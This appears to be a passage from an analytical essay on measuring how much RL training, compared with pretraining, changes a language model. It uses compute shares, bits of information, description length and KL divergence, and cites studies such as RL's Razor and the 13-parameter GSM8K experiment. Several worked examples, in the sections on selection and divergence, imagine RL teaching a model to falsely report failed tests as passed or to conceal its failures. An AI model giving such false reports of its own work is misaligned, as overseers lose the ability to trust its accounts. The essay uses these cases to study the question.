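All these ratios assume that training can be divided into pretraining and RL. For R1-Zero the division is mostly clear, but between the two stages DeepSeek spent 119,000 GPU-hours training the model to handle longer texts, more than it spent on the RL run. Counting those hours as pretraining lowers the ratio of RL to pretraining from 3.8% to 3.6%, while grouping them with RL as "everything after pretraining" raises it to 8.3%.

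Many developers now include a stage called midtraining, in which the model continues to predict tokens but on carefully selected material, such as worked solutions. Midtraining uses the method of pretraining for much the same purpose as RL, and researchers classify it in different ways. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* divides a budget between midtraining and RL, giving RL 20%, 50% or 80% in its mixed runs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) subtracts pretraining compute in some of its charts and counts midtraining and RL together. It also compares training in stages with a unified approach, which can mix midtraining data directly into RL updates. Unified training did better on all three evaluations at small and large budgets, while staged training was sometimes better at medium ones. If developers adopt the unified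 approach, a single update to the weights may belong to both midtraining and RL.

RL can also serve as a pretraining method. A developer can have a model write out reasoning before it guesses the next token of an ordinary document, then reward it if the guess is right. This resembles pretraining because the model is predicting human-written text, but it is RL because the model learns from scored rollouts of its own. A FLOP count can measure the compute this training used, but it doesn't show whether that compute should count as pretraining or RL.

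The hardest cases involve one model learning from another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, to fine-tune smaller models such as Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek used only SFT on these models, with no RL, yet they learned to reason by imitating a model that RL had shaped. If RL moves a model away from human habits of thought, another model that imitates its output could move part of the way too, even with an RL share of zero.

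DeepSeek-V3 is an example. DeepSeek made the chat version by further training the base model, partly on reasoning from a teacher model in the R1 series. This took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but that total leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. One could add the teacher's RL compute to the student's total, but a teacher can have thousands of students, and adding the full amount to each would count the same computation thousands of times.

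Even the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained partly on text written by AI. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books for pretraining and didn't deliberately add any AI-written text. But in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models partly by RL from human feedback, so some of the behaviour that RL had produced in those models may have reached the base model through its pretraining data.

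### What companies have disclosed

R1-Zero's RL share of a few percent or less can't be generalized to more recent models. *Grok 4* (July 2025) announced that xAI had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. RL's share can't be calculated from these statements, because xAI's announcement gives no compute figure for either pretraining or RL, and Grok 3's RL compute is unknown. Many people nonetheless infer that the two stages used about equal compute, which would make RL's share about half.

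The coding company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used 20 times as much RL as for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all that post-training was RL, RL's ratio to pretraining rose from above 5% to more than 100% in a few months. Under the crude rule that a model keeps a fraction 1 − s of its human prior, Composer 1.5 would have kept less than half. Cursor tested the model's coding but not its character, so we can't tell from these figures whether it did.

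For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts "additional training and RL" at 85% of total compute. The rest went into the starting model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The 85% figure doesn't give RL's share alone, because it doesn't separate RL from any continued pretraining. Cursor used both to train the preceding version, Composer 2, from the same starting model.

Outsiders guess that the share for the largest companies' models is anywhere from about 20% to more than half, usually with little evidence. Small experiments can suggest what share would be efficient. Shen and colleagues found that the best share for performance on reasoning tasks rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. We can't infer from this result what any company spends or whether its model is becoming less human.

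### A compute ratio in European regulation

The European Commission uses a compute ratio that doesn't require separating pretraining from RL. Under its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold is equivalent to a quarter of the combined compute for the original training and the modification.

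The Commission offers this ratio as an indicative test of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's abilities or risks. The test is practical because companies can often estimate compute before training. It also treats continued pretraining, SFT and RL alike, so nobody has to decide how to classify midtraining. Composer 2.5 would far exceed the threshold, since 85% of the total compute is nearly six times the remaining 15%.

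As a measure of change, the threshold has the same weaknesses as any count of effort. If an outside company had taken DeepSeek-V3-Base and carried out the R1-Zero run, it would have used less than 4% of the original compute, in either GPU-hours or FLOP. That is far below the threshold, even though the resulting model would have been five times as accurate on the AIME. Another company could cross the threshold by spending months on training that barely changed the model. A regulator may accept some errors of both kinds in exchange for a rule that companies can apply. But such errors undermine the ratio argument, because it uses the number to predict what a particular model will be like.

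## Bits: information received, length of the change, and selection

Compute and steps measure what developers put into training. To measure what training did to the model, some writers count bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Every bit is the same size, which makes the unit appealing for comparing pretraining with RL, but people use it for three different quantities, whose values can differ greatly even within a single training run.

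Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe a run small enough to show all three. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and used RL to train 13 added numbers. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school maths word problems. Accuracy on other problems from the same collection rose from 76% to 91%.

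The size of this RL run in bits depends on whether we measure the information received, the length of the change to the model, or selection. During training, a program checked four answers to each problem on each of three passes through the set, and the 90,000 pass-or-fail results could carry at most 90,000 bits of information. The change to the model consisted of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.2, which is about a quarter of a bit of selection (log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26).

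### Information received

Ord's analysis for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative starts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Identifying one of them takes about 16 bits, so a model could learn at most that much from one token of pretraining text. A model that already knows how common each token is could learn about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain to be learned from it.

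An RL reward usually reports only whether a rollout passed. If p is the probability of a pass, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information from a pass/fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when the success rate p is 50%. When p is 1%, it falls to 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is a predictable failure. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for long reasoning rollouts, so RL supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents whose tasks run to a million tokens, the figure is less than a millionth of a bit per token.

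These figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb everything it receives. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

One bit per rollout is also a limit on the average, so a single surprising result can carry much more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner who must work out which of many possible rules governs a task. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one predicts that a certain rollout will pass, a pass identifies the rule and gives the learner 10 bits. But the learner gave that pass only a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the average over passes and failures is about 0.01 bits.

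DeepSeek scored 5.3 million rollouts for correctness and format during RL. Each check could supply at most one bit, so the model received at most 10.6 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, or 5.5 terabytes. RL's share of the information was therefore at most about one part in four million. The true share was probably well below that, because the checks would have supplied a full bit each only if their results had been as unpredictable as coin tosses throughout the run.

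By the same reasoning, one estimate for newer models is that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it took half of the training compute. The estimate for its share of the change to the weights is also 0.01%, unless pretraining and RLVR use drastically different learning rates.

### Why fewer bits need not mean less change

The weight change can't be inferred from the amount of information received. The reward determines the direction of the adjustment and influences its size, but the adjustment applies to every token of the rollout, and the rollout's text determines which weights change.

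If a faulty checker passed or failed rollouts by tossing a coin, each result would carry a full bit and the weights would keep moving, but none of those bits would have anything to do with the task. Other differences between the stages can make weight changes smaller in RL. A rollout is text that the model was already fairly likely to write, so each token may call for a smaller correction than a token of human text. Learning rates can also be lower in RL. DeepSeek's rate for most of pretraining was about 70 times its rate for RL. Researchers can measure weight changes directly, so they don't need to infer them from bits.

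Another objection is that some bits matter far more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is particular facts, such as which bus goes to the hospital in a given town. Forgetting a million such facts would hardly affect whether the model is dangerous. A disposition to deceive would matter a great deal, yet it might take very little information to specify. Even a general method of learning can be short, since the code for a complete RL algorithm fits in a few hundred lines.

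This objection shows that a small share of the bits could have a large effect on character, but not that those bits come from RL. Pretraining also teaches goal-like patterns of behaviour. A base model that reads "I'm freezing" may well continue the text with the speaker fetching a coat, and once the model can use tools, the same expectation can produce an action. Some of the bits that matter most for character therefore come from human text.

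A related argument concerns why RL works so well with so little information. Companies have seen clear gains after as few as ten RL steps, which would be impossible in pretraining. The proposed explanation is that all of RL's bits concern success at the task, whereas most bits in pretraining concern things like the exact wording of a sentence. Pretraining may contain the same useful information, but the effect of that information on the weights gets lost among the effects of everything else. This would also explain why training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts tends to work worse than RL, even though imitation provides a target for every token.

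Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Over many rollouts, the features that help a model succeed correlate with high rewards, so their effects accumulate, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. In SFT, the model sees only an example answer, with nothing to mark which parts matter, so it has to learn all of it. Consistent with this explanation, RL reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, while SFT reached 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and SFT only 84%. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT examples were not the model's own answers, and the researchers note that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

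If the explanation is right, an hour of RL can be worth as much to a company as an hour of pretraining, despite the difference in bits. It would also explain why RL needs a capable base model, since a few well-targeted bits can improve a skill the model nearly has but can't teach it a language from nothing. Ord also suggests that RL produces deep ability in the tasks it targets but little breadth. He points to earlier game-playing systems, where RL training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

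The ratio could instead count only the bits that bear on human character. For R1-Zero, RL would then match pretraining if only one pretraining bit in four million were relevant and every RL bit were. Nobody has measured how many of the bits in human text shape a disposition such as honesty, so a fraction that small can't be ruled out. But most of the rewards in R1-Zero's training concerned mathematics and similar problems, so most of RL's bits may have been irrelevant to honesty too. Until someone can determine which bits are relevant, the count of bits received can't show whether pretraining or RL shapes character more.

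### The length of the change

The description length of a change is the number of bits in the shortest instructions for making it. It can be much smaller than the information received, as the 208 bits in the GSM8K run illustrate. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, a common claim that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training merely brings that knowledge to the surface.

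They define the complexity of a task, C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T. C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program may also use a model with weights θ. A program that scores 90% on school maths problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle both English and arithmetic. With a good model, the program might only need to load the model and add a few examples to the prompt. The drop from C(T_δ) to C(T_δ | θ) measures how much the model contributes to the task.

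No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Their programs contained compressed examples for the prompt, compressed training data for fine-tuning, or small sets of extra weights. They counted the bits in each program's script and data but not in standard software libraries. The results are upper limits on the shortest length, because a shorter program might exist.

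Some of the programs were very short. The best pretrained models in the study scored below 30% on GSM8K without any adaptation, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4%, about six percentage points higher, took 1.2 million bits, about 275 times the length. The length of the change therefore depends on the target score.

The same researchers compared a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, at three stages of training. With random weights, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whichever program they tried. The base model could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits (600 kilobytes). The post-trained version scored as well or better, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference to its score. Across the models and tasks, pretraining made strong performance possible with programs of hundreds of kilobytes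 to gigabytes, and post-training cut the necessary length to about a kilobyte or less.

This supports the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But developers had post-trained these models on training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test in the same comparison, so the post-trained models may already have contained much of what the programs had to supply to the base models. Post-training also includes SFT and other methods, so RL can't be credited with the whole reduction.

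Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that aims to separate drawing out an ability from teaching it. Their excess description length (EDL) compares two totals. One is the model's total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it. The other is the loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on training example i, n is the number of training examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

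Suppose two models each train on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.5 bits. The first model's loss reaches its final level after 20 questions, so its EDL is at most 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, averaging 1.25 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 bits. Although both models start and end with the same loss, the first model's lower EDL suggests that it already had the ability and needed only a few examples to start using it. If the answers were random, EDL would be about zero however long training lasted, because learning them would not help with new questions.

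*Bits That Count* applied EDL to real models on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more. If a few bits were enough to make a model deceitful, the likely explanation would be that it had already learned how to deceive from human text, as part of the human prior.

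However, EDL as defined can't measure both halves of the ratio, because it applies to supervised learning, where each example has a correct label. In pretraining, each token of the text is a label, but in RL the model writes the text itself, and the rollouts change as the model does.

### Thirteen numbers and billions of weights

A short description can produce a widespread change, and the method used by Morris and colleagues shows how. For each matrix of weights W that they adapted, the new matrix was

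W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W into its main directions, and the P matrices are random and fixed. RL trains only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which can be shared by all the layers of the model. Changing one of these numbers shifts many weights at once. The directions of these shifts are fixed before training, so the description of the change is short.

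The gain was smaller in another of the group's comparisons, which took its starting score from earlier work. There, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, a gain of 3.6 percentage points instead of 15. But on six harder sets of maths problems, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights with RL raised it to 55.2%, so 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain.

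Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the necessary knowledge, so RL only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Meta's Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. But *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found something similar on a range of tasks and models, where training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

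There are several problems with turning these findings into a ratio, even though they seem to favour the ratio argument by making RL's change look minute beside pretraining. One is that nobody has a good estimate of the description length of pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues couldn't calculate how much a base model contributes to a task, because that would require finding the shortest program that performs the task without a base model.

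The upper limits can be very loose, as their longest program shows. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach the base model's best score on GSM8K. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. A program that long could ignore the base model and supply a finished one, so this estimate would absurdly imply that pretraining contributed nothing.

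Description length also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add or remove a constant number of bits. This hardly matters for a program of several gigabytes, but it can substantially change the length of one that is a few hundred bytes. By Stevens's test, a scale that allows an added constant isn't a ratio scale. The lengths of successive changes also don't add up. If RL reverses something that pretraining did, the shortest description of the whole change from the random weights to the finished model can leave out both steps, so it can be shorter than the two separate descriptions combined.

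Even a perfect measure of length wouldn't show how much human character survives. The instruction "You are a con artist. Never admit a mistake." is 44 characters long, or 352 bits before compression. Adding it to a capable model's prompt could change the tone and honesty of nearly every answer. The instruction can be that short because pretraining has already taught the model what a con artist is.

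### Bits of selection

Bits of selection measure how much training raises the probability of a chosen outcome. If the probability rises from p to q, the number of bits is log₂(q / p), so each doubling counts as one bit.

An argument for the dominance of pretraining uses an invented task. A randomly initialized network completes it with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the base model with a probability of 0.1%, and the finished model with a probability of 90%. The calculation is:

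- Pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 97 × log₂ 10 ≈ 322 bits
- RL: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) = log₂ 900 ≈ 10 bits

RL supplies about 3% of the total. The starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is invented but reasonable, since a random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have that chance of producing one particular 20-token answer.

This measure is additive. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities for the random network, the base model and the finished model. Then

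log₂(p₁ / p₀) + log₂(p₂ / p₁) = log₂(p₂ / p₀),

because p₁ cancels. The measure also has a true zero, which means no change in probability, and it refers to the same outcome in both stages. It therefore meets the basic conditions for a ratio about as well as FLOP do, and it concerns what the model does instead of what the developer spent.

People who make the argument readily accept that the ratio doesn't reflect practical importance. RL's 10 bits are the whole difference between a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, which is useless for most purposes, and one that succeeds nine times in ten, which may be very valuable.

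RL's share also depends on how long the answer is. If the task required 40 particular tokens instead of 20, the random network's probability of success would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. Pretraining would then supply about 654 bits, and RL's share would fall from 3% to 1.5%, even if the base model and the finished model succeeded as often as before.

### Whether the base model could already do it

The 3% figure assumes that the base model sometimes succeeds before RL begins. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, so a large sample can reveal abilities that a single attempt would probably miss.

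Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and other starting models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

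In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of solutions it can reach. To check whether the base model was simply guessing, they examined its reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

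Researchers at NVIDIA disputed this conclusion in 2025 with a longer form of RL called ProRL. They reported that RL-trained models could solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and argued that RL can discover new solutions if it runs long enough. But their charts stop at 256 attempts, so the base model might have succeeded after thousands or millions.

A sceptical reply to ProRL uses arithmetic. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible number of attempts would reveal a success. If RL raises the chance of getting each step right to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, even though the result looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*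 (2026) develops the same idea mathematically and argues that RL makes formerly unsolvable problems solvable by improving existing skills.

More recent experiments suggest that Yue's group was partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model couldn't solve and found that some became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Overall pass@256 can fall at the same time because RL also reduces the variety of the model's answers, so a fall in pass@256 is poor evidence that the model has learned nothing new. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a base model with a trillion weights. They describe an early phase when the range of solvable problems expands, followed by a long phase when the model gets better at problems within that range.

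Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition is almost meaningless for a language model. A standard model gives every token a probability above zero, so even a random network would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. Whether RL adds a new ability is then a question of degree, which can be expressed in bits of selection.

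In the 20-step example, RL supplies 20 × log₂(0.95 / 0.1), or about 65 bits, compared with 10 in the original case. But a random network is also much less likely to solve a long problem. If each step requires ten particular tokens, its probability of completing all 20 steps is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Pretraining then supplies about 3,255 bits, and RL's share is 2%. So even if ProRL is right that RL can make unsolvable problems solvable, pretraining still accounts for nearly all the selection.

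This result can be expected in almost every case. RL can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like DeepSeek's, a behaviour with a probability well below one in 5.3 million will probably never appear. Raising a behaviour from one in 5.3 million to near certainty takes about 22 bits. RL can add more than this in stages, by improving the steps of easy problems until the model begins to solve harder ones. But pretraining has usually supplied hundreds of bits before RL begins, so RL's share will be small whether or not it ruins the model's character.

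### Selecting a bad disposition

The same calculation works for unwanted behaviour. Suppose the outcome is a particular 20-token lie that conceals a model's failure at a task. A random network produces this lie with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the base model with probability 1%, and the finished model with probability 50%. Pretraining supplies log₂(10⁹⁸), or about 326 bits, and RL supplies log₂ 50, or about 6 bits. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 98% of the selection.

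The model used to tell this lie after one in a hundred failures and now tells it after half of them, even though, by the ratio argument, a model with so small an RL share should have kept nearly all of its original character. The 98% figure is correct, but most of those bits went into teaching the model to write a sensible English sentence about the task, which it needs to do whether it lies or tells the truth.

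Comparing the lie with an honest admission of the same length isolates honesty. For simplicity, suppose the trained models always give one reply or the other. The random network is equally likely to produce either, so the odds are 1 to 1. In the base model, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the admission, and in the finished model they are back to 1 to 1. Pretraining moved the odds by log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, towards honesty, and RL moved them 6.6 bits back. By this measure, the two stages made equal and opposite changes, and the finished model has none of the preference for honesty that the base model learned from human text.

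## Divergence and weight change: how far each stage moves the model

Bits of selection describe one outcome at a time, such as a particular lie, but training changes the probabilities of all possible outputs together. The size of that overall change is the distance between the model before and after a stage, regardless of the resources the stage used. Researchers measure this distance using either the model's output probabilities or its weights.

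### KL divergence

The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions A and B over the same outputs, it is

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(y) log₂(A(y) / B(y)),

where the sum covers every output y. The logarithm is the number of bits by which A favours an output more than B does, and the formula averages those bits over the outputs that A produces. The average is zero if A and B are identical and positive otherwise.

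KL(A‖B) depends on the order of A and B. Suppose a base model hedges in one answer out of ten, and RL reduces this to one in a million. KL(final‖base) is only 0.15 bits, because it averages over the final model's answers, which almost never contain a hedge. KL(base‖final) is 1.5 bits, because a tenth of the base model's answers have become nearly impossible under the final model. KL(base‖final) is therefore more sensitive to human habits that a model has lost, but the penalties in RL algorithms usually use the other order.

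KL is a promising common measure for pretraining and RL because it applies equally to a random network, a base model and a finished one. It depends only on what the models would write, so batch sizes and hardware don't affect it. The essay *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) explains that both stages can also be described as reducing a KL divergence.

### What each stage minimizes

Let h be the distribution of human text and m the model's distribution. The average pretraining loss, −Σ h(y) log₂ m(y), equals H(h) + KL(h‖m), where H(h) is the unpredictability of human text. Training can't change H(h), so lowering the loss means lowering KL(h‖m).

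RL looks different at first, because it maximizes a reward. With a penalty for straying from the base model, the quantity to maximize is

E_m[r(y)] − β KL(m‖base).

Here E_m is the average over the model's own outputs, r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If we use natural logarithms and move the reward inside the logarithm, this becomes

−β E_m[ln m(y) − ln(base(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

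The product base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

m\*(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximize is now −β KL(m‖m\*) + β ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on m, the maximum comes when KL(m‖m\*) is zero, which means m = m\*.

Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, which raises the success rate to 45%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and the success rate exceeds 99.9%. In both cases, the proportions among the correct answers don't change. If the base model words a correct solution politely three times as often as rudely, so does m\*. The ideal result of this kind of RL therefore keeps the base model's habits wherever they don't affect the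 reward. In practice, however, the essay reports that RL tends to collapse onto a few favoured outputs even when the target distribution is varied.

Both stages thus minimize a KL divergence, but in different directions and with different targets. KL(h‖m) becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write, so pretraining pushes the model to cover the whole range of human text. KL(m‖m\*) mainly penalizes the model for writing things that are rare under m\*, so the model can do fairly well while leaving out much of what m\* covers. The pretraining target is also the same whichever network a developer trains, but the RL target contains the base model as a factor, so the same reward would give a different target for a different base model.

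Each divergence is the gap that remains between a model and its target, and good training makes it small. Dividing one by the other would therefore compare how much each stage left undone. To compare how far each stage moved the model, we need the divergence between the model before the stage and the model after it.

### Why the two distances need not add up

Let "start" be the random network. The distance covered in pretraining is KL(base‖start), and the distance covered in RL is KL(final‖base). For RL to have a share of the total, these should add up to KL(final‖start). To check, write the ratio final/start as (final/base) × (base/start). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

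KL(final‖start) = KL(final‖base) + E_final[log₂(base/start)].

The last term looks like KL(base‖start), but it averages over the final model's outputs instead of the base model's. The distances add up only if those two averages are equal.

The distances moved in the two stages can add up to far more than the final model's distance from the random network, as an example with four tokens shows. After a failure, a model is asked "Did the tests pass?" and can answer "no", "yes", "partly" or "unsure". The random network gives each answer a probability of 0.25. The base model gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so it usually tells the truth. RL then swaps the probabilities of "no" and "yes", so the final model says "yes" 70% of the time. Pretraining moved the model 0.64 bits and RL moved it 1.68 bits, for a sum of 2.33. But the final model is only 0.64 bits from the random network, exactly as far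 as the base model was, because the last term in the formula is −1.04.

The sum can also be too small. If RL had strengthened the base model's preference by raising "no" to 0.97 and lowering the others to 0.01 each, the two stages' divergences would have added up to 1.00 bits, but the final model would have been 1.76 bits from the initial model.

| What RL does | Start to base | Base to final | Sum | Start to final |
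|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps "no" and "yes" | 0.64 | 1.68 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
| Strengthens "no" | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

RL accounts for 72% of the summed movement when it makes the model lie and 36% when it makes the model more truthful. In the second case, the model became more attached to the answer it learned from human text, but someone who saw only the 36% would conclude that it had lost about a third of its human prior.

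KL doesn't add up within a single stage either, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change. Moving the probability of one of two answers from 50% to 60% gives a KL of 0.029 bits, and moving it from 60% to 70% gives another 0.031. Measured directly, the move from 50% to 70% gives 0.119 bits, about twice the sum. An engineer who saved copies of the model more often during RL and added up the KL between successive copies would therefore get a smaller total for the same run.

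The ratio R / P might be meaningful even though the sum isn't, just as dividing the density of lead by the density of water is meaningful but adding them isn't. Both terms are in bits, and zero means no change. But both depend on which prompts the researcher uses. A model can change a great deal on mathematics problems and hardly at all in conversation, so its KL divergence is always an average over some chosen set of situations.

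### Divergence and forgetting

The best evidence that this kind of distance tracks how much earlier ability a model keeps comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, using different settings. Each version was trained on one new task: mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some runs used SFT, and others used RL with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks that included general knowledge, common sense and programming. The RL models got better at the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. The SFT models lost much more for the same improvement, especially when the new task was mathematics.

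To find out what predicts this forgetting, they used a much smaller network. They pretrained it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognize clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. KL(base‖final), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and RL. KL(final‖base) explained 93%, and three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL(base‖final) explained 71%.

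The training method seemed to affect forgetting only through the distribution it produced. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that let the small network reach perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, the network forgot even less than with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same result as RL.

RL tends to stay close to the base model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose you discard all of a model's wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. Of all the distributions that always succeed, the result is the closest to the original model. Its divergence from the original is log₂(1/p), where p is the original success rate. If p is 0.1%, the divergence is about 10 bits, nearly the same as the selection that RL supplied in the earlier invented task. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of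 RL converges to the closest successful distribution the model can represent, under simplifying conditions that real networks don't strictly meet.

This helps the ratio argument less than it may seem to, because forgetting was predicted from the distance a model moved after pretraining, without dividing that distance by any measure of pretraining. Every language model in the comparison had the same starting point, so the amount of pretraining did not vary and played no part in the result. The benchmarks also mostly tested abilities, and a model could keep its general knowledge and still become less honest, or the reverse. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

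### Where in a text the changes fall

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba measured the change one token at a time. RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to AIME problems, and at each position the team compared the next-token probabilities of the base model and the RL-trained model. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed 1 bit.

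The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in a version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% in SimpleRL, a version trained under tighter constraints. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. Where RL made a large change, it mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. These large changes were more common near the beginning of a solution, which sets the approach, and to a lesser extent near the end.

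The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. As the base model wrote each solution, they replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices, and its accuracy rose towards the RL model's. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The RL model's advantage at mathematics therefore came from a few tokens in each solution.

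The Jensen–Shannon divergence also allows a rough comparison with pretraining, but its upper limit of 1 bit makes the pretraining figure almost meaningless. A random network spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, while a base model usually concentrates on a few tokens, so the divergence between them is close to 1 bit at nearly every position. On these mathematics solutions, the average for RL can't be much more than 0.17 bits with DAPO or 0.02 with SimpleRL, which would make RL's distance at most about 17% of pretraining's with DAPO and 2% with SimpleRL. However, once two models rarely give high probability to the same tokens, further differences between them hardly change the divergence, so a base model with a tenth as much pretraining might give nearly the same figure.

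KL has no such limit, but averaging it over many tokens can hide an important change. Suppose RL changes a single word in a 500-token report on some failed tests. The base model writes "passed" instead of "failed" 1% of the time, and the final model does so 90% of the time. The KL(final‖base) at that word is about 5.5 bits, or 0.011 bits per token over the whole report. A random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 has an uncertainty of 16.6 bits per token. If the base model's uncertainty is 3 bits, pretraining moved it 13.6 bits per token, over a thousand times as far as RL did, even though RL made the report usually false.

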